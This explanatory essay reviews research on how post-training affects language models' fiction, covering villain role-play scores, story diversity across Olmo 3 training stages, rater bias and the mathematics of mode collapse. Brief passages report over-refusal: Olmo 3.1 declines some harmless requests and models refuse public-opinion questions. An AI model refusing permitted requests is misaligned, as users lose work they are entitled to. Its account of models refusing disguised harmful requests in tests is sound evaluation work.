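In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their meeting into a shouting match. The judge deducted 5 points because its Maeve gave away vital information too easily and 3 because she snarled and raged. If she spoke ten times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a tense battle of wits. Its Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless provocation and, also over ten turns, would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1.

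The table gives the average scores for all the models, along with each level's share of the full collection.

| Level | Kind of character | Share of collection | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragon | Virtuous and altruistic | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoist | Self-serving, but not necessarily malicious | 27.5% | 2.71 |
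| 4. Villain | Tries to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores fall at every step, but nearly three-quarters of the total decline comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Scores drop only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. The pattern is the same whether the prompt describes the model as being the character or as playing it.

Villains scored worst when their traits included hypocrisy (an average penalty of 3.55), deceit (3.54) or selfishness (3.52). Manipulative villains had an average penalty of 3.39, and cruel ones 3.33. Openly aggressive characters could be easy to play. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, compared with 3.84 for Roger of Conté, a deceitful schemer from a fantasy novel.

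Letting a model reason before it wrote made little difference on average. Across seven models that can run with or without it, reasoning left the average score for moral paragons at 3.23 and moved the average for villains from 2.59 to 2.57. The villain score rose from 2.71 to 2.82 for DeepSeek-V3.1 but fell from 2.48 to 2.33 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth of 18 entries and Claude Opus 4.1 sixteenth, although both ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Yi and colleagues consider the Claude models strongly safety-trained and take the gap between the two rankings as evidence that safety training makes models worse at playing villains.

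### Whether safety training is the cause

The gap between the two leaderboards is weak evidence, because Arena doesn't specifically measure acting. A model could rank high there and still play every role only moderately well. It is fairer to compare how well each model plays villains with how well it plays moral paragons. The scores below are for the seven models with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Moral paragons | Villains | Drop |
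|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the largest drop, by a small margin. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest, at 0.81, followed by Grok 4 Fast at 0.75. The Claude models seem to lose somewhat more than average, but so does Grok. Yi and colleagues could compare only finished products, because they had no measure of how much safety training any model had received and no version of any model without it.

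Refusal training also doesn't explain well where the largest drop occurs. Developers write refusal policies about violence, crime and sexual content, and playing a man who schemes for his aunt's inheritance need not involve any of these. If refusal training were the main cause, the scores should fall most sharply at the villains. A general habit of pleasantness better explains the drop at the egoists. Models spend much of post-training learning to be agreeable and useful, and a model that learned this too well would struggle to play anyone selfish. Preference training could produce that habit even at a company with no interest in safety.

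Honesty training is a more plausible cause, since deceit and hypocrisy are among the traits with the largest penalties. But the trait figures don't clearly support this. Loyal moral paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than manipulative villains, even though no safety policy discourages loyalty. Each character also averages about six traits, so the penalty listed under "deceitful" may partly reflect mistakes in portraying the character's other traits.

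The rarity of villains in fiction, rather than post-training, might explain a small part of the result. Only 2.6% of the characters in the collection are villains, and if novels in general are similar, models have had few to learn from. That could account for the small drop in performance from egoists to villains. It hardly accounts for the larger drop before it, because models play egoists much worse than moral paragons even though egoists are more common in the collection.

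Scheming characters may be harder to write than aggressive ones. A convincing manipulator has to want one thing, appear to want another and remember what everyone else in the scene believes, whereas a character like Begbie only has to lose his temper. This would explain why models made cunning characters openly aggressive. Yi and colleagues suggest instead that safety training penalises deceptive language more than aggression. Their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Reasoning didn't help on average, though we might expect it to if planning were the only obstacle.

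Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. The fall of 0.43 between the second and third levels equals the bonus for about three turns of dialogue, and the researchers do not say how often characters at each level spoke. The judge's deductions are also questionable. It took 4 points from Claude's Erawan for revealing family history about his brother, but in the novel's version of the scene, Erawan rejects Maeve because she is his brother's wife. The judge might have marked down the original author for the same thing. The researchers do not report checking its scores against human readers.

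A matched comparison could settle much of this. Researchers could repeat Olmo 3's post-training with the safety prompts replaced by the same amount of ordinary conversation, then give both versions the same roles. The effect of interest would be:

$$E = (V_0 - V_s) - (H_0 - H_s)$$

*V* and *H* are the average scores for villains and heroes, with *s* marking the model that had safety training and 0 the one that did not. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general loss of acting ability. A clearly positive *E* would mean that safety training helps make villains harder to play than heroes. An *E* close to zero would mean that it does not, even if both models played villains badly. Human readers should score the dialogue without knowing who wrote it, with passages from the original novels mixed in to show how well a skilled writer scores on the same scale.

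This experiment would mainly test refusal training, because Olmo 3 has no separate set of honesty examples to remove. It would also need a third model, trained on the same safety prompts plus examples of convincing fictional villains. If that model acted well and was just as safe, the loss of acting ability would come from the training method. The safety tests must also check whether the model stops acting when it should. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to assigned roles, includes a suitable game villain who must stay threatening and never admit that it is a game, but must de-escalate immediately if the player shows real distress or uses the safeword "lantern".

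## How stories change from one training stage to the next

Two papers from 2024 made an early case that alignment, which trains a model to fit human values and preferences, makes its writing repetitive. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. Each version invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine. The base model's customers ranged from children to people nearly 70 and covered all 16 types in a popular personality test. The chat model's customers were almost all women, aged 28 to 35, with names like Emily or Samantha, and nearly all of them loved the machine.

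Mohammadi blamed RLHF. But the reward used to train Llama-2's chat version combined a helpfulness score with a safety score, and Meta had also fine-tuned the model on examples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training. Mohammadi also used "creativity" to mean only variety, and did not test whether either version wrote well.

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models in the GPT-3 family. The newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and kept using names such as Amara and Rachel, whatever kind of author the prompt described. Hamilton suspected "overalignment". However, the previous model had also been trained with RLHF and did not repeat itself in this way, while gpt-3.5-turbo had additional training for conversation. On this evidence, conversational training is at least as likely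 a cause of the repetition as safety training.

### Following one model through its training

*Narrative Flattening*, published by Li and colleagues in May 2026, tested four public versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model and the versions saved after SFT, preference training (DPO) and RLVR. The researchers cut human stories short and had each version write the rest.

The human stories included 3,023 published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 by recruited writers who worked from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations from each version of the model. They compared these with the author's ending, so model and author always started from the same characters, events and tone.

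One measure concerned how a story moves between subjects. A program turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which places sentences on related subjects close together. Li and colleagues then measured the distance from each sentence to the next and calculated:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here μ is the average distance in one continuation and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the distances vary. The score is high when a writer stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another, and low when the writer moves on by about the same amount every time.

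The *New Yorker* authors averaged 0.105. The base model scored 0.096, the SFT version 0.089, and the last two versions 0.081, which is 22% below the human level. The final model's steps were slightly larger than the authors' on average (1.167 against 1.133) but varied less (0.095 against 0.117). Shuffling the sentences lowered the human score by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005, so most of the difference comes from how human writers order their sentences, staying in one place for long stretches and then breaking away suddenly.

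The base model and the SFT version should be compared with care because they received different prompts. A base model only continues text, so it was given just the opening of the story. The later versions were also told to continue it in the same tone, style and voice. When the researchers reran the base model with a similar instruction placed above the story, its score rose to 0.100, close to the human score of 0.101 for the stories in that check. The final model scored 0.079. Post-training therefore seems to account for nearly all of the loss of unevenness.

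The same check gives a different result for style, where most of the apparent drop in variation came from the prompt. Li and colleagues measured how much writing style varied from one story to the next. In the main comparison, the base model's style varied six times as much as that of the *New Yorker* authors, and the final model's varied about half as much as theirs. In the stories used for the check, adding the instruction cut the base model's variation from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The final model's was 0.37, so training roughly halved the variation that remained.

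The later stages all used the same instruction, so comparisons between them are more reliable. Among the five continuations of a single opening, variation in style fell by more than half between SFT and preference training, then rose slightly after RLVR. The *New Yorker* stories differ greatly in style from those in the other two collections, but the final model's continuations of all three were almost indistinguishable on this measure, despite the instruction to keep the original voice.

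### Less anger, but as much sadness and affection

Li and colleagues also used a classifier to label each sentence with one of 27 emotions, or none, and grouped the emotions into families. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each of the main families for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion in the sentence | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
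| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth (love, care, gratitude and similar) | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Conflict fell from almost half of the base model's sentences to under 8% of the final model's, while neutral narration more than tripled. The largest drop in conflict came at SFT. The change of prompt explains only a little of the overall decline. The written instruction lowered the base model's combined share of conflict and surprise from 79% to 69%, but the final model's share was 21%.

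The base model's figures may also overstate the anger in its continuations, which averaged only 12 sentences of about 41 words each. Human-written sentences averaged about 16 words, and a longer sentence gives the classifier more chances to find an emotion.

It is fair to say that post-training toned down the base model's overheated prose, as a good editor would, but went too far. Li and colleagues argue that the final model ended up further from human writers than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the gap from the human level grew from 15.5 percentage points to 16.4. The gap shrank from 26.7 points to 12.3 for conflict and from 11.5 to 8.0 for surprise.

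Their other reply is stronger. The final model departs most from the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors worked on. Its combined share of conflict and surprise was 20 points below the authors' in that collection, but only about 6 or 7 points below in the other two. A reader of literary fiction would therefore find a good deal missing, even if a reader of amateur fiction might notice little wrong.

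The other rows of the table are relevant to the complaint that models have become cold, although "warmth" here describes what happens in the story, not how the assistant treats its user. The base model's fiction was the coldest. SFT brought warmth and sadness close to the human level, where they stayed, and fear ended slightly above it. The model writes more fear and grief than a human author, whereas a model that had learned to avoid everything dark should write less.

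The main emotions missing from the model's stories are anger and surprise. This resembles the weakness with selfish characters in the role-play tests, and it is consistent with a model that has learned to be agreeable. It is also consistent with safety training that discourages hostile language in particular, so the table does not rule out safety training as a cause. The table is evidence against the idea that everything unpleasant has been removed from the model.

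Li and colleagues compared only the base and finished versions of three other model families. On the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma-3-12B. The share also fell in Olmo, but to about half the human level of 41%, while Qwen ended close to that level. How flat the fiction becomes seems to depend heavily on the training recipe.

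The classifier put only about two-thirds of test sentences in the right broad category, although the researchers calculate that such errors would hide differences between human and model writing and could not create them. More importantly, these are all measurements of text. No readers judged the stories, and Li and colleagues make no claim about quality, so we can't tell from these results whether a story with less anger and steadier pacing is dull or just quiet.

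### Stories that are better one at a time and more alike together

An April 2026 study covered more kinds of writing and did compare quality. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and code. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning:

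$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

*K* is the number of answers, 16 here, and *e* is the list of numbers that represents the meaning of one answer. The formula averages over every pair of answers. The cosine is 1 when two answers mean the same thing, so *D* is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time.

Olmo 3 has several branches trained from the same base model. The Think branch reasons before it answers, and its SFT examples came from just two other models. The Instruct branch answers directly. It starts from the Think branch's SFT version and adds a round of SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference training. The table shows how each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

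| Branch | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full recipes lost about two-thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Nearly all of the Think branch's loss came at SFT. The Instruct branch began its own SFT from that narrowed model and regained some variety, possibly because its examples came from more sources, but lost much of that gain in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when variety disappears.

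On story prompts, diversity fell by 63% in both branches. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and 16 from the trained models to about 2.6. In the Think branch, the stories became more alike in meaning even as a score for varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model was telling much the same story in different words. A writer who looks only for repeated phrases could miss the loss of variety.

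Yet in pairwise comparisons, a language model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in stories and won only about half of its comparisons.

Training can raise the quality of a model's stories while reducing their diversity. Suppose someone asks a base model and a trained model 16 times each for a story about a stolen violin. The base model produces an advertisement for violin insurance, several openings that drift off topic, two ordinary crime stories and one strange, excellent story told by the thief's deaf mother. The trained model writes 16 competent stories in which the thief hears the owner's daughter cry and brings the violin back. The trained model's stories would win nearly every pairwise comparison, but all 16 use the same idea.

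Losing some of this variety therefore does no harm, because the measure counts even an insurance advertisement as a different answer. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could estimate how much by measuring diversity again among only the correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of the fall was in the variety of wrong answers. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did. Stories have no correct answer, so nobody can divide the 63% in the same way.

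How much the loss of variety matters depends on what someone wants. A person who asks for one bedtime story is better off with the trained model. But a novelist looking for ten possible endings, or a magazine that receives thousands of submissions from people using the same assistant, gets less variety, which a comparison of single stories cannot detect.

Making the Think models answer without reasoning first hardly changed the diversity of their answers on most tasks. It raised the diversity score for stories slightly, by 0.046, but training had lowered that score by 0.34.

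### What human readers and model judges prefer

The 97% win rate isn't decisive, because the judge was GPT-4.1 mini and language models tend to favor machine-written fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave human raters and a model judge the same 200 short stories. People wrote half of the stories and five language models wrote the rest, but neither the raters nor the judge were told which were which.

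| Quality, rated out of 5 | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Model judge on human stories | Model judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The human raters saw no significant difference between the AI and human stories in creativity, originality or surprise, but they found the AI stories more authentic and more fully elaborated. The model judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities in the study and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Even among the human stories, its scores for surprise were almost unrelated to people's scores.

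The raters' verdict is fairly favorable to trained models, because the human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction that people wrote in response to online prompts. It agrees with the finding that Olmo's continuations differ less from ordinary fiction than from the *New Yorker*. But raters saw individual stories, so their ratings do not measure variety across stories. Tutone and colleagues also found that automatic scores, including one designed to measure creativity, hardly correlated with the human ratings. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning, according to one of these scores, tended to get slightly lower ratings for creativity.

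Evidence from expert readers is older. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 test in which experts and three models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) marked stories against the same set of creativity tests. The models' marks barely correlated with the experts', and the experts agreed only moderately with each other (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). All three models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models as judges, but disagreement among experts would limit how closely any judge could match them.

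Model judges do better on questions with clearer answers. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on questions such as a story's genre, its tone, whether it was complete and whether it followed the prompt. Two people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The survey also notes that model judges are fairly reliable at ranking whole systems but much less reliable at judging single stories.

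Karouzos and colleagues compared whole systems, and the base model often fails at basics that a judge can recognise, such as staying on task. The trained models probably write better stories on average, but the 97% figure is poor evidence that those stories are creative, because a judge that rewards polish would also prefer them.

### Poems and opposing views

A model whose usual output is uniform may still be able to write differently. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for this ability in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* by generating more than 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had language models write the requests, so that no single wording would steer the results.

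The typical poem was predictable. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66%. Mistral's models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. That collection has only 1,442 poems, and common rhymes tend to take up a larger share in bigger collections, so the real difference may be smaller.

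Still, even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. The models retained the rarer words and rhymes but seldom used them. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, which describes the output better than the cause, since a model saves no effort by choosing "light" over another word. Similarly, models that refused a question about public opinion often still had the answer.

Open refusals cannot explain the sameness, because Matthews and Hamilton had to remove them from only 0.03% of the poems, even though the subjects included incarceration. Safety training could still make a poem milder without causing a refusal. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so their poems cannot show which stage of training was responsible. They also did not judge the quality of the poems. The two Olmo models had the least repetitive vocabulary of the 16 models, which suggests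 that models from other developers may be no more varied than the one whose fiction Li and colleagues found flat.

If rare material survives training, a writer might be able to get it by asking, provided the model can still follow an instruction that goes against its habits. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with everyday decisions that people from different cultures might reasonably make differently, such as whether to put personal freedom or the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose the same side every time, and tested them repeatedly during training.

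The models soon took the trained side by default. With more training, they also got worse at choosing the other side when told to, including on subjects that had not come up in training. This ability declined later when the models answered in their own words. The same thing happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF. In DPO and RLHF, which penalize drifting away from the original model, a weaker penalty made the decline worse.

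Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable or unwilling to give the opposing answer. They showed each model two answers and asked which one expressed a given view. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this simpler test too, so refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures. The loss was largely reversible. By the end of training, Llama-3.1 could hardly do either task, but a short round of practice at recognising both views raised both scores above 90%. The model mostly kept its trained preference. The practice questions closely resembled the test, so the scores may overstate the recovery.

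This experiment used neither fiction nor safety data, and its training was far more one-sided than any commercial recipe. But it does show how a model could become bad at writing cruel or selfish characters without ever refusing to. If a model's training examples always showed the considerate response, the model might become less able to produce an inconsiderate one, even when a story calls for it. No one has tested whether ordinary safety training is one-sided enough to do this.

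### How much of the change comes from safety data

The Olmo 3 training data described earlier suggests that safety examples were probably not the main cause of lost variety in one branch, the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Only about 4% of its SFT examples and 6% of its preference prompts concerned safety, yet it lost 62% of its variety at SFT, with declines on all 15 tasks, including mathematics and news summaries. It is hard to see why examples of declining dangerous requests would make a model solve equations in fewer ways. Karouzos and colleagues instead suggest that the loss came from using just two models to supply the training answers, which would reduce variety in every subject.

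A small share of the data can still have a large influence, particularly on a narrow kind of writing. A few thousand examples that treat violence with caution might affect murder scenes without changing anything else. That effect would not show up in an average over 15 tasks or in a collection of *New Yorker* stories in which murders are rare.

The timing also suggests that learning to refuse did not make the fiction flat. Refusals of sensitive survey questions by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, described earlier, almost doubled during the final stage of training, but in the fiction experiment that stage changed very little. Conflict went from 8.4% to 7.7% of sentences, and the unevenness of theme did not change.

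Tests by Ettinger and colleagues suggest the same thing. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Think model harmful requests disguised to get past its training. It refused 17.6% of them after SFT, 17.5% after preference training and 25.6% in the finished version. A later release, Olmo 3.1, refused 71.7%. The refusal rate barely changed during preference training, the stage at which surprise and variety clearly dropped in the fiction experiment.

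The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues tested the Instruct branch, which had different training data. Refusals are also an imperfect sign of safety training, because the training could soften a model's tone early on without making it refuse more. Refusal is unlikely to be the main cause of flat fiction in Olmo, based on this evidence, but that does not rule out other effects of the safety examples.

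Neither of the stage-by-stage studies removed only the safety examples, which would be a direct test. Both used versions the Allen Institute had already released. RL-Zero comes closest because it skips SFT and preference training, but this removes the safety examples along with everything else in those stages, including the examples that teach a model to answer a request well. It keeps 93% of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. The matched comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, described earlier, isolated the effect of safety data much better but did not measure creativity.

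Two public models already allow a cheaper comparison. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter Think model share their SFT and preference training, but version 3.1 refuses almost three times as many disguised harmful requests. It also answers only 92.3% of the harmless requests that look like them, compared with 99.7% for version 3.0. Researchers could give both models the same unfinished stories, including some violent ones, and have readers judge the endings without knowing which model wrote them. If the endings were equally good and varied, a stronger tendency to refuse would not by itself make fiction flatter. If version 3.1's endings were worse, the cause could still be the extra reinforcement learning, so the next step would be to repeat that training with and without safety examples.

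## Why training narrows writing, and how it can be avoided

Safety examples made up a small share of Olmo 3's training data, but post-training removed about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Part of this loss comes from the mathematics of preference training, which can make a model's answers more alike even when none of the training concerns safety.

### What preference training aims for

Preference training, as described earlier, maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward for that answer. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer the probability

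$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the optimum, we can rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so *J* is highest at π*.

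GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of any two answers, *a* and *b*, at this optimum. *Z* cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \; e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

A small gap in reward therefore becomes an exponentially large gap in probability. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, it ends up more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model.

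Output that concentrates on very few answers is usually called "mode collapse", and researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that it does, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires all the high-reward answers to be likely. Their definition is more useful for a writer, since a story with a probability of one in 10^43 will never appear in practice.

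*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the tendency to narrow to the first half of the objective, the average reward. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same top-scoring answer gets the same average reward as one that varies among ten top-scoring answers. The penalty counteracts this tendency but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

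GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, so some of the collapse must come from the way training proceeds.

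Researchers also disagree about the penalty itself. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the strength of the penalty and the gaps in reward matter more than which of two standard divergences a developer chooses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, argue that other divergences are an overlooked remedy. Their work concerns problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't settle the question for fiction.

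None of this mathematics describes supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which the Think branch of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety.

### A preference for familiar text

Since equal rewards leave the starting ratios alone, something must separate equally good stories before the formula narrows the choice between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the cause is the raters' taste for familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

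$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

Here *u*(*y*) is the true quality of the answer. The second term is a bonus for typical text, measured by how probable the base model finds it, and α is the size of the bonus. When we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, the bonus becomes an extra power of *p*:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \; e^{\,u(y)/\beta}$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β.

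Suppose a model can open a story about a stolen violin in three equally good ways, and that α/β is 3. The power is then 4.

| Opening | Starting probability | Fourth power | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner finds the case empty | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.87 |
| The thief boards a night train | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.11 |
| The maker carves the scroll, a century earlier | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |

Each value in the last column is a fourth power divided by the sum of the fourth powers, 0.0722. Before training, two stories from this model had a 62% chance of opening differently. After training, the chance was 24%, although the training did not make any of the openings better or worse.

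This calculation has no term for safety. A company that trained a model only to tell stories, and never to refuse anything, would get the same result. Safety training could still add to the narrowing by changing *u*. If a safety grader took 0.1 off the score of every story with a bleak opening, and β were 0.1, the odds of a bleak opening would fall by a factor of about 2.7.

### Why developers can't just train less

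The exponential effect that makes a model's stories alike also makes its refusals reliable. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer to a dangerous request, and the unsafe answer scores 1 point lower. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives the safe answer about 22,000 times as often as the unsafe one.

A developer could get more varied stories by raising β to 0.5, which holds the model closer to its starting point. If α is 0.3, the value implied by the violin example at the original setting, the three openings would have probabilities of 0.60, 0.26 and 0.14. But the safe answer would be only about seven times as likely as the unsafe one, so roughly 12% of answers to that request would be unsafe.

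The developer can avoid a tradeoff between safety and variety by also raising the penalty for an unsafe answer from 1 point to 5. The odds of a safe answer then return to about 22,000 to one, and the openings stay varied. In practice, the weaker training would also affect everything else the reward teaches, such as following instructions. But the calculation shows that the same safety is possible without the same loss of variety, at least when a grader can reliably tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

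### How strong the preference is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, then tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality with two large base models, and α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5.

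They also checked 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference collections, using five base models. In every case, the base model assigned the higher probability to the raters' preferred answer in about 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 was the rater for one of the collections, so replacing people with a language model would not necessarily remove the preference for more probable answers.

These results are good evidence of a preference for typical text, but some of that preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. HelpSteer consists mostly of ordinary requests to an assistant, and readers may value familiarity less in fiction.

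The size of the effect is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.003 on the whole. With β at 0.1, the power in the formula would be about 1.03, and the three openings would hardly change. With β at 0.001, it would be nearly 4, as in the example. The same taste among raters could therefore have a much larger effect in one company's training than in another's.

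### Where the recurring names come from

The formula also predicts that training will exaggerate whatever the base model already tends to write, but some of the best-known habits of AI fiction don't fit this well. For *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B invent 10,000 people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid, though that is far from the most common first name in English writing.

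A better explanation may be that the preferred answers themselves contain these names. According to Li and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. This would make sense if another language model wrote the preferred answers, as happened with Olmo 3, because the model in training would learn the names the other model uses most along with its better qualities.

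The two explanations have different remedies. Developers need to correct the reward if raters reward typical text, and they need more varied answers to train on if the names come from the preferred answers. They can do either without changing what the model refuses.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt rather than the model. In Verbalized Sampling, instead of asking "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to the new request is a varied set of jokes.

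The tests covered models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the method with asking for one text at a time and with asking for a plain list. An automatic score measured how much the texts differed in meaning, and people separately rated how different the two texts in a pair were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of the texts.

| Task | Request | Automatic diversity (0–100) | Diversity rated by people (1–4) | Quality (0–100) |
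|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | One at a time | 11.4 | 1.90 | 61.9 |
| Poems | Plain list | 18.3 | 2.07 | 61.2 |
| Poems | With probabilities | 21.9 | 2.39 | 61.0 |
| Stories | One at a time | 22.2 | 2.74 | 59.3 |
| Stories | Plain list | 29.6 | 2.76 | 56.9 |
| Stories | With probabilities | 34.7 | 3.06 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | One at a time | 30.0 | 1.83 | 84.0 |
| Jokes | Plain list | 58.8 | 2.93 | 82.8 |
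| Jokes | With probabilities | 62.5 | 3.01 | 82.8 |

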